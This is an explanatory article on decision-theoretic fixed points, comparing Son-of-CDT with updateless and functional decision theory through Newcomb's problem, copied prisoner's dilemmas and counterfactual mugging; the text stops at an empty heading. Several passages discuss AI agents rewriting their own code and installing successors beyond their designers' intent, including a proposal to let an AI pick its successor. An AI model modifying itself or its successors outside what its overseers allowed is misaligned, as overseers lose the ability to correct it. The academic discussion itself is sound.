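# Fixed points of decision theory: Son-of-CDT compared with updateless and functional decision theory

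## What is a fixed point of decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with certain beliefs and goals should choose between available acts. On most versions, the agent should maximise expected utility. To do this, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the largest sum. The versions differ in which probability they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent has chosen the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the act would cause the outcome, and holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect.

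Some agents can also choose their decision theory. A person may adopt a new principle, a computer program may rewrite its own code, and either may build a second agent to act in its place. The agent must use its current decision procedure to make this choice. A decision theory is a fixed point if an agent that follows it and can choose any procedure for the future sees no gain in choosing a different one.

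CDT is not, in general, a fixed point. The procedure a CDT agent would replace itself with is called Son-of-CDT. It differs from the two best-known proposals for replacing CDT, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). A UDT agent carries out the plan that looked best before it had observed anything, while an FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anything runs or predicts that function.

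### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle on which EDT and CDT disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. Dollars stand for utility throughout.

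An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction:

- Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So it takes one box. It would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. If her accuracy is *q*, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *q* and taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*), so taking one box is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005.

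A CDT agent instead reasons that its choice cannot cause box B to be full or empty, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both acts. Taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both.

Neither camp disputes the other's calculations, and causal decision theorists grant that one-boxers tend to end up richer. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, quotes a well-known reply by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a two-boxer named Rachel admits that it would have been better for her to be the type of person who refuses the $1,000. But she says that, given the type she is, $1,000 was the most she could get. When she wishes she were the other type, she is wishing for that type's options, and she still thinks taking the money was right.

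### Choosing a procedure

Rachel's wish can't change anything once the predictor has acted, but an agent that thinks about the problem beforehand may be able to act on such a wish. Yudkowsky considers a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's problem later and can rewrite its code now. It can leave its code alone, or it can rewrite it, changing only what it does in Newcomb's problem, so that it takes only box B. The predictor has not yet examined the agent, so the rewrite will be one of the causes of her prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, leaving the code alone has an expected value of $11,000, and rewriting it has an expected value of $990,000.

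These are the same figures the EDT agent gets. A choice of code made before the prediction causes the prediction, so the causal and evidential probabilities of a full box are equal. The CDT agent therefore gives up two-boxing for purely causal reasons.

Yudkowsky does not conclude that the agent will install this particular patch, since it might prefer some third algorithm. Settling that requires comparing all the candidates. Suppose an agent follows a theory *D*, has certain beliefs and utilities, expects to face problems from some class, and may install any procedure on some menu. It calculates the expected utility of installing each procedure, as *D* defines expected utility, and installs the one that scores highest. The successor map *S* takes each decision theory *D* to the procedure its followers would install, *S*(*D*). *D* is a fixed point when *S*(*D*) = *D* or, if several procedures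 tie for the highest score, when *D* is among them.

The term comes from mathematics, where *x* is a fixed point of a function *f* if *f*(*x*) = *x*. Squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1, and repeated squaring starting from one half approaches 0. The definition of the successor map also allows several fixed points, and where an agent ends up may depend on where it began. The agent uses *D* to rank the candidates, so a CDT agent and an EDT agent can agree about every fact and still install different successors.

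Two related ideas have similar names. Decision instability arises within a single choice. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* defines a theory as unstable if its advice changes as the agent changes its mind about what it will do. This happens to a CDT agent in the Death in Damascus case, where a man must choose between two cities and Death is probably waiting in whichever one he chooses. A proposal called FixDT concerns fixed points of belief, which are beliefs that are true given that the agent holds them, and has the agent pick the best of these.

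### Self-recommending rules

In 1982, Brian Skyrms asked whether a decision theory would endorse itself. He called a sequence of decision problems a "world", and the choice of a decision theory for the whole sequence the "world decision problem". He observed that a rule might recommend adopting a conflicting rule for some worlds, but would be self-recommending for others.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) turns this into a definition. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns to each decision problem one of the acts available in it. A perspective is a pair of degrees of belief and utilities. A rule is self-recommending from a perspective if the strategies that describe its followers' behavior are among those it ranks highest from that perspective. A strategy records only what an agent does, so this test is coarser than a programmer might want and treats two programs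 that reason differently but always act alike as the same.

No sensible rule recommends itself from every perspective. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that she will forget this before she can bet on it, would rather be disposed to always bet on heads than to follow EDT. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar would do best to go and not drink, but if she expects to give in once there, EDT advises her to stay at home. Neither case counts against EDT, so Meacham sets aside agents who expect to lose information, change their values or break the rule, and asks whether the two standard theories recommend themselves to everyone else.

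EDT is not a fixed point when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because doing so gains it another $1,000 and its choice no longer tells it anything about the contents. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. Before looking, the agent would assign a much higher expected utility to the rule of taking only box B whatever it sees.

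Meacham's counterexample for CDT does not involve a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one after another at ever shorter intervals. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10. Each piece adds a little value, and no single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so a CDT agent accepts every one and finishes at 1 − 10 = −9. If she had followed a rule of taking only the first hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

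### What the answer depends on

Whether a theory is a fixed point depends partly on the problems the agent expects. Yudkowsky calls a problem action-determined if its payoffs depend on nothing about the agent except acts it has already performed, and decision-determined if they may also depend on what the agent will decide. He argues that on action-determined problems no algorithm can outperform CDT, so a CDT agent has no wish for a different one. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, and a CDT agent that expects to face it does want a different algorithm. The claim about action-determined problems looks slightly too strong, because Eve's fate depends only on what she eats and she would still be better off with another rule. The claim needs a restriction, probably to finite runs of choices.

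If the class also includes problems whose payoffs depend on *how* the agent reasons, almost any sensible theory will fail on some of them. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence offers a parent box A, with $1,000, and box B, with $2,000, and will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order. Choosing box A in order to save her doesn't work, because the superintelligence can read the parent's reasoning. A program with access to its own code could save the daughter by adding an exception, for that one hour, that makes it take the alphabetically first box without calculating anything. Hardly anyone would conclude that alphabetical order is the better theory of choice. Discussions of fixed points therefore tend to consider only fair problems, in which payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on how it decides.

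Whether a theory recommends itself also depends on which changes the agent is permitted to make. Suppose that Eve can bind herself, when Satan makes his first offer, to stop after a hundred pieces. CDT permits her to do so, and she stays in Eden. Meacham shows that if agents always have such binding acts, EDT and CDT both recommend themselves, because a single act that the theory already approves leads to the result of the best strategy. He does not count this in their favor, because adding options creates a different problem, and an agent without those options still does badly in the original one. For a program that can edit itself, binding and rewriting may also be the same event. The successor map records which procedure runs afterwards, and a CDT agent that has bound itself to one-box no longer runs CDT on Newcomb's problem.

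Whether CDT favors a rewrite also depends on when the agent considers it. A CDT agent that first thinks about Newcomb's problem while standing in front of box B has nothing to gain from a rewrite, which could now only cost it $1,000. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a case in which CDT's advice changes with the timing of an edit. Two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Under CDT, a programmer who can edit one of the programs after the copying should make it defect, because the edit does not affect the other. CDT also recommends that a programmer who writes the code before the copying make it cooperate, since that code determines both moves.

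### Consistency and stability

A fixed point only has to be among the best successors by its own standard, and others may do equally well. Reflective consistency is therefore different from reflective stability. A decision system is reflectively consistent if it can approve building a system like itself. A property of a system is reflectively stable if systems with the property approve only successors that also have it.

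A satisficer is an agent that either does nothing or carries out some plan whose expected utility exceeds a threshold. Building another satisficer with the same threshold can be such a plan, so the design is reflectively consistent. It is not reflectively stable, because building an agent that maximises expected utility may also exceed the threshold, and the satisficer will then approve of that just as readily. By contrast, an agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will ordinarily approve only changes that leave it maximising paperclips, so its goal is reflectively stable.

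An agent can be stable in some properties and not others, so a paperclip maximiser that would keep its goal may well not keep its decision theory. If it runs CDT and expects predictors to reward it with paperclips based on how they predict it will choose, it will abandon CDT to get more paperclips.

### Why fixed points come cheap

An agent whose code refuses every change is a fixed point, because it chooses itself over any alternative. Such an agent need not be stupid. Yudkowsky imagines a causal decision theorist so proud of clear thinking that no sum of money could make up for abandoning it. This agent expects to lose the million and still refuses to be rewritten. It is reflectively consistent, but only trivially, because it places immense value on running one particular algorithm, apart from anything the algorithm achieves. Yudkowsky also notes in a footnote that an agent that always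 takes the alphabetically first option will never switch to another decision theory, since none comes before "alphabetical".

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, finds that some theories that philosophers and economists have taken more seriously also easily pass the test of self-recommendation. He treats choosing a decision theory as a decision problem in which the options are theories and the agent does not know which problem it will face. A theory that permits every option passes because it permits itself. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, also passes. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the agent might face a problem in which every option yields 0, so every decision theory has a worst case of 0. Maximin therefore permits them all, including itself. A stricter maximin, which also forbids any option when another is at least as good in every state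 and better in some, recommends itself too, so leniency alone does not explain the result.

Other theories fail the test. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious agent give extra weight to bad outcomes, for instance by squaring the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. In one of Pettigrew's calculations, an agent that squares these probabilities expects to do better with any exponent between 1.2 and 2 than with its own exponent of 2. It would therefore install a less cautious successor, though it does not rate plain expected utility, which has an exponent of 1, above its own rule.

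The statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory recommends itself. In any problem, an expected utility maximiser picks the option that is best by its present beliefs, so by those beliefs no rival theory does better on that problem, or on average across all the problems the agent might face. The proof assumes that the state of the world is independent of the agent's choices. Newcomb's problem breaks that condition, since what is in box B depends on what the predictor expects the agent to do. Pettigrew leaves the causal and evidential versions of the theory for later work.

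The stubborn agent and the alphabetiser are easy to dismiss, but it is harder to say what should follow if several serious theories each endorse themselves. Yudkowsky raised that possibility in 2018, while discussing what a self-improving AI could work out without help from its designers. He remarked that decision theory has multiple fixed points, and that CDT evolves into the weirder Son-of-CDT rather than into FDT. He compared this with utility functions. An agent can become far more capable without acquiring the goals its makers wanted, and the same may be true of the decision theory they wanted.

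## What does causal decision theory turn itself into?

A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself if it gets the chance early enough. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* puts clock times on the problem, which helps show what the agent will write. In this version, the agent gains the power to edit its own code at 7am. A predictor scans its brain, uses the scan to predict its choice, and at 9am either puts the million in box B or leaves the box empty. The agent then chooses.

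If the scan happens at 8am, the scanner will find the code the agent installs at 7am. As before, a one-boxing program is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing program $11,000, so the agent installs the one-boxing program.

If the predictor scanned the agent at 6am, nothing the agent does at 7am can change the scan. Whatever the probability that the box is full, a one-boxer would get $1,000 less than a two-boxer, so the agent still takes both boxes. The predictor may be just as well informed in this case, since she can foresee from the 6am scan that the agent will be able to edit itself at 7am, and what it will write. But a CDT agent counts only the effects of its rewrite, and the rewrite doesn't affect her prediction.

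At 7am, the agent wants a successor that takes one box if the scan comes after 7am and both if it came earlier. Sometimes the successor can't find out when the scan happened. Let *r* be the probability that it comes after 7am. One-boxing earns $979,000 more in expectation than two-boxing if the scan comes after 7am, and $1,000 less if it came earlier. The agent therefore installs unconditional one-boxing if 979,000 × *r* is greater than 1,000 × (1 − *r*), which is true when *r* exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%.

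Hardly anyone disputes the advice for the later scan. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, where committing means turning one's future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. Self-control does not solve the problem of the earlier scan. Meacham describes a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent with a perfect ability to bind itself still takes both boxes and gets $1,000, because the prediction was made before it could commit.

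### Paying to be bound

An agent that can't edit its code may be able to hire someone to constrain its choice. In Yudkowsky's example, a CDT agent that knows the predictor is coming pays an assistant to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000.

Once the predictor has made her prediction, the same agent will pay to get rid of the assistant. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor foresaw this too and left box B empty. With the assistant's gun pointed at it, the agent gets nothing. If it pays $100 to send the assistant away, it can take the $1,000 in box A and end up $900 better off.

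The philosopher Simon Burgess treated these two attitudes as parts of a single strategy in 2004. He divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor obtains her information. He argues that in the first stage the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so it should commit to taking one box. In the second stage, the evidence supports taking both. Soares and Fallenstein cite Burgess when they observe that CDT tells an agent to pay for the opportunity to precommit.

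Burgess offers the division as a resolution of the problem. Yudkowsky objects that the agent can predict at the outset that it will want to reverse its own decision, and that it pays both to make the decision and to reverse it. Behavioral economists call a person irrational for paying a dollar to throw a switch and another dollar to throw it back. The comparison is fair about the wasted money, though a causal decision theorist can answer that the switch does something different once the prediction has been made. An agent that can rewrite itself needn't make either payment. It installs a program that takes one box, so it needs no gunman and has no wish to dismiss one.

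### A second chance to change

Newcomb's problem gives the agent one moment at which to change. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case with two, in which the agent accepts a rewrite at the first and refuses it at the second:

1. At *t* = 1 the agent may rewrite itself.
2. At *t* = 2 a machine copies the agent.
3. At *t* = 3 each of the two agents may rewrite itself.
4. At *t* = 4 they play a prisoner's dilemma against each other.

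As in the simpler case, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent cares only about its own payoff.

Working backwards is easiest. At *t* = 4, an agent that is still running CDT assigns some probability *p* to the other's cooperating, and holds *p* fixed when comparing its options. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects whatever *p* is.

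At *t* = 3 the agent could turn itself into a cooperator. But the other agent already exists and runs on separate hardware, so the rewrite would have no effect on it. Becoming a cooperator is again worth 2*p*, and remaining unchanged is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent doesn't rewrite itself. Its copy does the same calculation on the same inputs and makes the same choice, and they get 1 each. Since the two are identical, either both will rewrite themselves or neither will, but the calculation leaves this out because it holds the other agent fixed.

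At *t* = 1 there is only one agent, and whatever code it contains will end up in both players. If it installs a cooperator, both cooperate and it gets 2. If it leaves itself alone, it gets 1. A compromise would not do better. A program that cooperates with probability *c*, with the two copies randomising separately, has an expected payoff of 1 + *c*, which is highest when *c* is 1. (The copies must also be unable to tell which of them is the original. If they could tell, the agent would install a program that defects in the original and cooperates in the copy, and collect 3.)

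The agent at *t* = 1 has to replace the procedure that governs later rewrites as well as the one that governs its move at *t* = 4. If it patched only the move, its successor would still use CDT at *t* = 3 to decide whether to keep the patch, find that 2*p* + 1 is more than 2*p*, and remove it. The successor's copy would do the same.

Soares and Fallenstein attribute the agent's different choices at *t* = 1 and *t* = 3 to a change in what it imagines varying with its choice, since it has the same preferences and maximises expected utility both times. At *t* = 1 the other player's program lies in the causal future and varies with the rewrite. By *t* = 3 the copying has happened, and the program no longer varies. They call an agent's preferences, together with its way of working out what would happen under each act, its "optimization target", and say that a CDT agent's target drifts over time.

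A CDT agent at *t* = 1 can predict that its later self will choose very well by the later standard but get one unit less utility by the present one, so it acts to prevent the drift. Greater intelligence would not make the agent at *t* = 3 choose differently, because it has made no mistake by the standard it is using. For this reason, Soares and Fallenstein doubt that designers can build a capable AI system with a poor decision theory and leave the system to improve that theory.

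### The rule that a CDT agent installs

An agent that stops the drift at time *t* becomes a Son-of-CDT agent. It commits to the plan that looked best by causal reasoning at *t* and follows that plan in every later situation.

Let π stand for a policy, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Let P<sub>t</sub>(*o* ; π) be the probability, by the agent's beliefs at time *t*, that installing π at *t* would bring about outcome *o*, and let U(*o*) be the utility of that outcome. The agent scores each policy as follows:

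EU<sub>t</sub>(π) = Σ<sub>o</sub> P<sub>t</sub>(*o* ; π) × U(*o*)

It installs the policy with the highest score, π\*. After any later observation *s*, the successor performs π\*(*s*).

It matters that the agent chooses whole policies, because other parties may respond to what it would do in situations that never arise. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts the million in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. She is 99% accurate and scans the agent after it has adopted its successor. At the time of adoption, three policies score as follows:

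- Take both boxes whatever they contain: $11,000
- Take only box B whatever it contains: $990,000
- Take only box B if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty: $990,010

The last is the best of these. It earns an extra $10 because, in the 1% of cases in which the predictor makes a mistake, the agent can at least pick up the $1,000. When the successor sees a million dollars in front of it, it leaves box A behind, though an ordinary CDT agent would take both boxes. The successor uses its knowledge that the box is full to look up the right part of its plan, not to choose a new one.

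Son-of-CDT keeps what the agent learned before adoption, because those facts are already part of P<sub>t</sub>. It stops updating at time *t* but doesn't undo earlier updates, whereas UDT judges plans from a prior that comes before any observation.

In one online discussion of such rewrites, a sceptic asked for a proof that a CDT agent could not end up making worse decisions after the change. The agent can always choose the policy it would have followed unmodified, so the best available policy scores at least as high, if rewriting does not itself lower the agent's utility and nobody rewards or punishes the agent for how it computes its choices. This guarantee holds only when policies are scored by CDT using the agent's beliefs at *t*. An ordinary CDT agent looking at two full transparent boxes would consider the successor's choice a mistake.

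The same reasoning gives a CDT agent a motive to adopt its successor early. Suppose it could do so at 7am but waits until 8am, and a predictor scans it at 7:30. A successor adopted at 7am would take one box, but the one adopted at 8am takes both because the scan is already in the past. Waiting costs the agent $979,000 in expectation, as judged at 7am. Strictly speaking, "Son-of-CDT" names a family of procedures, one for each adoption time, which treat events between their adoption times differently.

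People can attempt something similar by making up their minds. A comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* presents a dialogue between Alice and Bob, two firm believers in CDT who have been discussing Newcomb's problem. Alice proposes that they precommit to one-boxing on the spot. The predictor supposedly has access to the way they really make decisions, so deciding to precommit might be enough. A reply identifies the result as Son-of-CDT and points out that Alice and Bob will still take both boxes if the prediction came before they talked, even if the predictor foresaw exactly how the conversation would end. Soares and Fallenstein show that a blackmailer who has an agent's original code can exploit the same weakness.

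### Is it the timing that matters?

Yudkowsky describes the successor of an agent that changes itself at 7am as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". LDT, or logical decision theory, covers FDT, UDT and related theories, which tell an agent to choose as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm wherever that output matters. In a prisoner's dilemma against a selfish clone, the successor cooperates if the clone was made after 7am and defects if it was made before. It defects against a clone made at 6am even though that clone will make exactly the same change to itself when it gets the chance.

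Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses voters to show how odd this is. Suppose a group of people can get what they want if enough of them vote, and one member adopted Son-of-CDT on her twentieth birthday. Bensinger says she will coordinate with friends because their thinking about voting converged with hers during the summer after that birthday, but not because they spent the previous summer together, had the same teachers throughout childhood, or belong to the same species. He sees no principled reason to draw a line at her birthday, and says the line is there only because she started out with CDT.

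The researcher Ben Garfinkel replied that she would ignore such correlations altogether, whichever summer they came from. Modifying herself doesn't modify her friends.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten friends. Each loses 1 by voting, and each gains 5 if at least five of them vote, whether or not she voted herself. The friends think so much alike that the other nine will either all vote or all abstain, so her own vote never decides the result. Let *q* be the probability that the nine vote. On her birthday she considers which policy to install for next year's election.

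In one version, all ten will attend the same lectures during the coming summer and form the same views. Her choice of policy has no effect on the lectures or on her friends. Installing "vote" is worth 5*q* − 1 and installing "stay at home" is worth 5*q*, so she stays at home. The correlation will form after her birthday, and Son-of-CDT ignores it, as Garfinkel says.

In another version, her friends will spend the summer finding out what she has resolved to do and then do the same. If she installs "vote", all ten vote and she gets 5 − 1 = 4, whereas otherwise nobody votes and she gets 0, so she installs "vote". Bensinger's example could be read either way, since friends who spend a summer arguing about voting may well influence one another.

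What counts, then, is whether the rewrite is among the causes of what the other party does. The date at which the two became alike is only a rough guide to that:

| Other party | When the likeness arose | Does the rewrite affect its behavior? | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor who scans the agent at 8am | After 7am | Yes | Takes one box |
| A predictor who scanned the agent at 6am | Before 7am | No | Takes both boxes |
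| A stranger who learns to reason like the agent at 8am, from the same teacher | After 7am | No | Defects |
| A clone from 6am that will read the agent's new code and match its move | Before 7am | Yes | Cooperates |

The slogan is right in the first two rows and wrong in the last two. It works for Yudkowsky's own examples because the later correlations in them arise when someone copies or scans the agent after the change. But Garfinkel went too far in concluding that the successor has no odd seam, since it still treats a clone from 8am differently from an otherwise identical clone from 6am. The seam lies between what the rewrite can causally affect and what it can't, which is not always the same as the division between later and earlier events. A decision on a distant planet might come an hour after the rewrite but be too far away for any signal from the rewrite to reach it in time, in which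 case the successor will treat that decision as fixed.

A participant in another early online discussion illustrated this with a stranger case. Just before the change, someone takes a snapshot of the agent that is detailed enough to predict everything it will do afterwards. Suppose one observer watches the agent's new behavior and responds to it, while another infers the same behavior from the snapshot and responds to that. The successor takes account of its influence on the first observer but not on the second. The person who had described the matter in terms of time agreed, and said they had used the simpler wording to help newcomers.

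A CDT agent would choose this hybrid over an LDT successor, because it doesn't expect the LDT successor to gain the million from predictors who made their scans before the rewrite. With a 6am scan, it values the hybrid at $1,000 more. One forum contributor argued that a CDT agent that wanted paperclips would install an LDT agent, which would collect the million from those earlier predictors too and could spend it on paperclips. The contributor later explained that the argument had assumed that starting up a new agent would make the predictor revise her prediction. If it would, the rewrite does affect what is in the box, and Son-of-CDT takes one box as well.

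### How the procedure got its name

The causal version of the description predates the name. In an early forum exchange, Yudkowsky remarked that causal decision theorists don't turn themselves into followers of timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. A reader asked why not, since a CDT agent can understand both theories and work out which has better results. The reader then suggested that the agent would replace CDT with an algorithm that was neither timeless decision theory nor UDT. The new algorithm would cooperate with agents that had some causal connection with its modified source code, but not with complete strangers.

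The reader thought that CDT agents would arrive at this algorithm reliably enough for it to deserve a name, and asked whether it had one. Yudkowsky knew of none and wasn't sure that it deserved one. He suggested that CDT itself might rarely appear except as a theory that human philosophers argue for. Others used "CDT++" as a stopgap. The name that stuck, "Son-of-CDT", follows a general pattern in which "son of X" means whatever an agent that follows X would turn itself into, so it identifies the procedure by its origin without describing how it works.

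### One algorithm or many?

Researchers dispute whether the name "Son-of-CDT" refers to anything definite. In the 2018 discussion where Yudkowsky spoke of multiple fixed points, the AI researcher Michael Cohen asked how another agent could tell which programs count as the "sons" of a CDT agent. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm on which CDT agents should converge, and that its properties are as well defined as those of CDT. Cohen replied that it "could be literally anything". A CDT agent will install whatever program its circumstances favor, and those circumstances include the kinds of adversary that are likely to exist.

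Cohen later developed the objection in an essay that recommends building an AI system as a CDT agent and letting it choose its own successor. An agent's source code can affect the world other than through the acts it produces, for instance if other agents read it and dislike it. If some of them have a vendetta against a certain kind of program, a CDT agent will avoid installing that kind. In general, Cohen expects the best program to have no simple form.

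The formula for EU<sub>t</sub> is compatible with both views. It is a single rule, but what it selects depends on the agent's beliefs, its utilities and the adoption time. For example, a CDT agent that expects large rewards for alphabetical reasoners will install an alphabetical reasoner. Yudkowsky's claim of convergence has to mean that agents in different circumstances could all install the same general program, which works out in each new situation which plan would have been best as judged at *t*. He does say the agent needn't list in advance the Newcomb-like problems its successor will meet.

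If all the problems are fair and computation is free, that general program is always among the best choices, because the outcome doesn't depend on how the successor arrives at its acts. If either condition fails, Cohen has a point. Someone may punish the general program for being the kind of program it is, or it may work too slowly, and a cruder program that suits the circumstances will then score higher. Most of the literature on these theories deals with fair problems, so the narrower claim is enough for comparing Son-of-CDT with UDT and FDT, though not for predicting what a real machine would write.

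Yudkowsky's comparison with CDT is also less reassuring than it might seem, because CDT isn't fully specified. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it requires a causal model in which the agent's act is a single node, and that nobody has shown how to draw one for an agent made of transistors or neurons. Son-of-CDT has the same problem, and its adoption time is also underspecified. Suppose the agent deliberates from 6:55 to 7:05 about what to install, and the predictor scans it at 7:00. The scan records half of the deliberation, from which the predictor can infer the rest. The successor takes one box if the model places the choice at 6:55, because the prediction is then an effect of the choice, and takes both boxes if the model places it at 7:05.

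## What do updateless and functional decision theory recommend?

Son-of-CDT follows the plan that looked best when the agent adopted it, so two agents that adopted their plans an hour apart may treat the same predictor differently. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent whose plan does not depend on when it was adopted. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI system's decision algorithm, *S*, which receives an input *X* containing all the agent's memories and sensory data and must return an output *Y*.

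Changing the output of *S* on *X* would affect every program that runs *S* on *X*, as well as any program that runs another subroutine that must, as a matter of logic, give the same output. Dai treats the physical world as a program of this kind. It may run *S* in several places, such as the agent's own hardware and a predictor's simulation of the agent. Under Dai's proposal, which became known as updateless decision theory, the agent picks the output that has the best results across all of these places.

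### Choosing from the prior

Dai revised the theory in 2010, and the original version now goes by the name UDT 1.0. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write it like this:

π\*(*o*) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E<sub>p</sub>(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*)

Here *o* is what the agent has observed, π\* is its policy and *u* is its utility. E<sub>p</sub> is the expected value under the agent's prior *p*, its beliefs before it observed anything, and "argmax" picks the act *a* that makes this value highest. The condition after the bar is that the agent's response to *o* is *a*. EDT would also condition on *o* having happened. UDT 1.0 doesn't, so worlds in which the agent never observes *o* keep their full weight.

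The counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009, shows the difference this makes. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this and has been told that the coin landed heads.

Paying on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 under the prior, and refusing has an expected value of $0. A UDT agent uses this comparison even after the coin has landed, so it pays.

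A CDT agent takes into account that the coin landed heads. Omega pays only on tails, so handing over $10 can't cause it to pay out. Paying is therefore worth −$10 and refusing $0. EDT gives the same figures. Paying would be strong evidence that Omega would have rewarded the agent on tails, but the agent already knows that the coin landed heads. Before the toss, both agents would have judged it worthwhile to agree to pay. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, calls both theories dynamically inconsistent for this reason.

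*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent problem without Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. (Bob's payoffs make honesty his best policy.) If Alice draws the low card and shows it, Bob answers 0 and she loses nothing, so an agent that updates on its card will show it. But if Bob knows she reasons this way, he will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws the high card. This policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob answers 0.5 every time and she loses only 25 cents. A UDT agent hides the low card because a policy of showing it would cost her more when she draws the high one.

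Despite the name, an updateless agent can still act on evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and before each draw it must state the probability that the next ball will be red. The policy with the best expected score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is also what an agent that updates in the ordinary way would state. What the agent says after one sequence of draws does not affect its score after a different sequence, so it can treat each sequence separately.

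Demski and colleagues describe a variant of the counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration flips first. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw. The agent should then pay if the probability of heads, given those flips, is below 10/11. Nine heads in nine flips would make that probability exactly 10/11, and a tenth head would make the agent refuse. In the other version, Omega's reward depends on what the agent would do after every series of flips it might have seen, and the agent pays whatever flips it saw. The agent therefore acts as if it had updated on the demonstration only when Omega's reasoning takes the demonstration into account.

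### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 selects a response to one observation at a time. Dai assumed that these separate choices would produce the best overall policy, then found a case in which they don't. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

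The agent is told when it is on its second turn, so it observes something different on each turn. UDT 1.0 therefore chooses the two responses separately, and each choice depends on a guess about the other. Let *p* be the probability, by the agent's prior, that its other self presses red. Pressing red is worth $5 × *p*, and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − *p*). Red is better if 5*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3.

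An agent with such a prior presses red on both turns and gets $5. It is right about its other self, and neither self could do better by changing only its own press. If the two turns looked identical, a single response would determine both presses, and the agent would press green.

Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax<sub>π</sub> E<sub>p</sub>(*u* | π\* = π)

Pressing green on both turns is worth $10, red on both is worth $5, and one of each, in either order, is worth nothing, so the agent presses green whatever it believed about itself beforehand. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) turns the formula into a procedure. Before receiving any input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and stores the best one, which it then uses to look up its output for each input.

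The formula closely resembles the one for Son-of-CDT, but it uses the prior instead of the agent's beliefs at the adoption time. It also counts everything the agent expects to be true if π is its policy, not only what installing π would cause. That includes what a predictor concluded about the agent long before the agent could have rewritten itself.

Choosing a whole policy at once takes a lot of computation. With 20 possible observations and two acts available after each, there are 2<sup>20</sup> policies, or more than a million, whereas UDT 1.0 compares only two acts when an observation arrives. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build powerful agents that select a whole policy in one computation, so they also look for proofs that an agent using UDT 1.0 would choose to keep it. *Embedded Agency* adds that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation.

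### Subjunctive dependence

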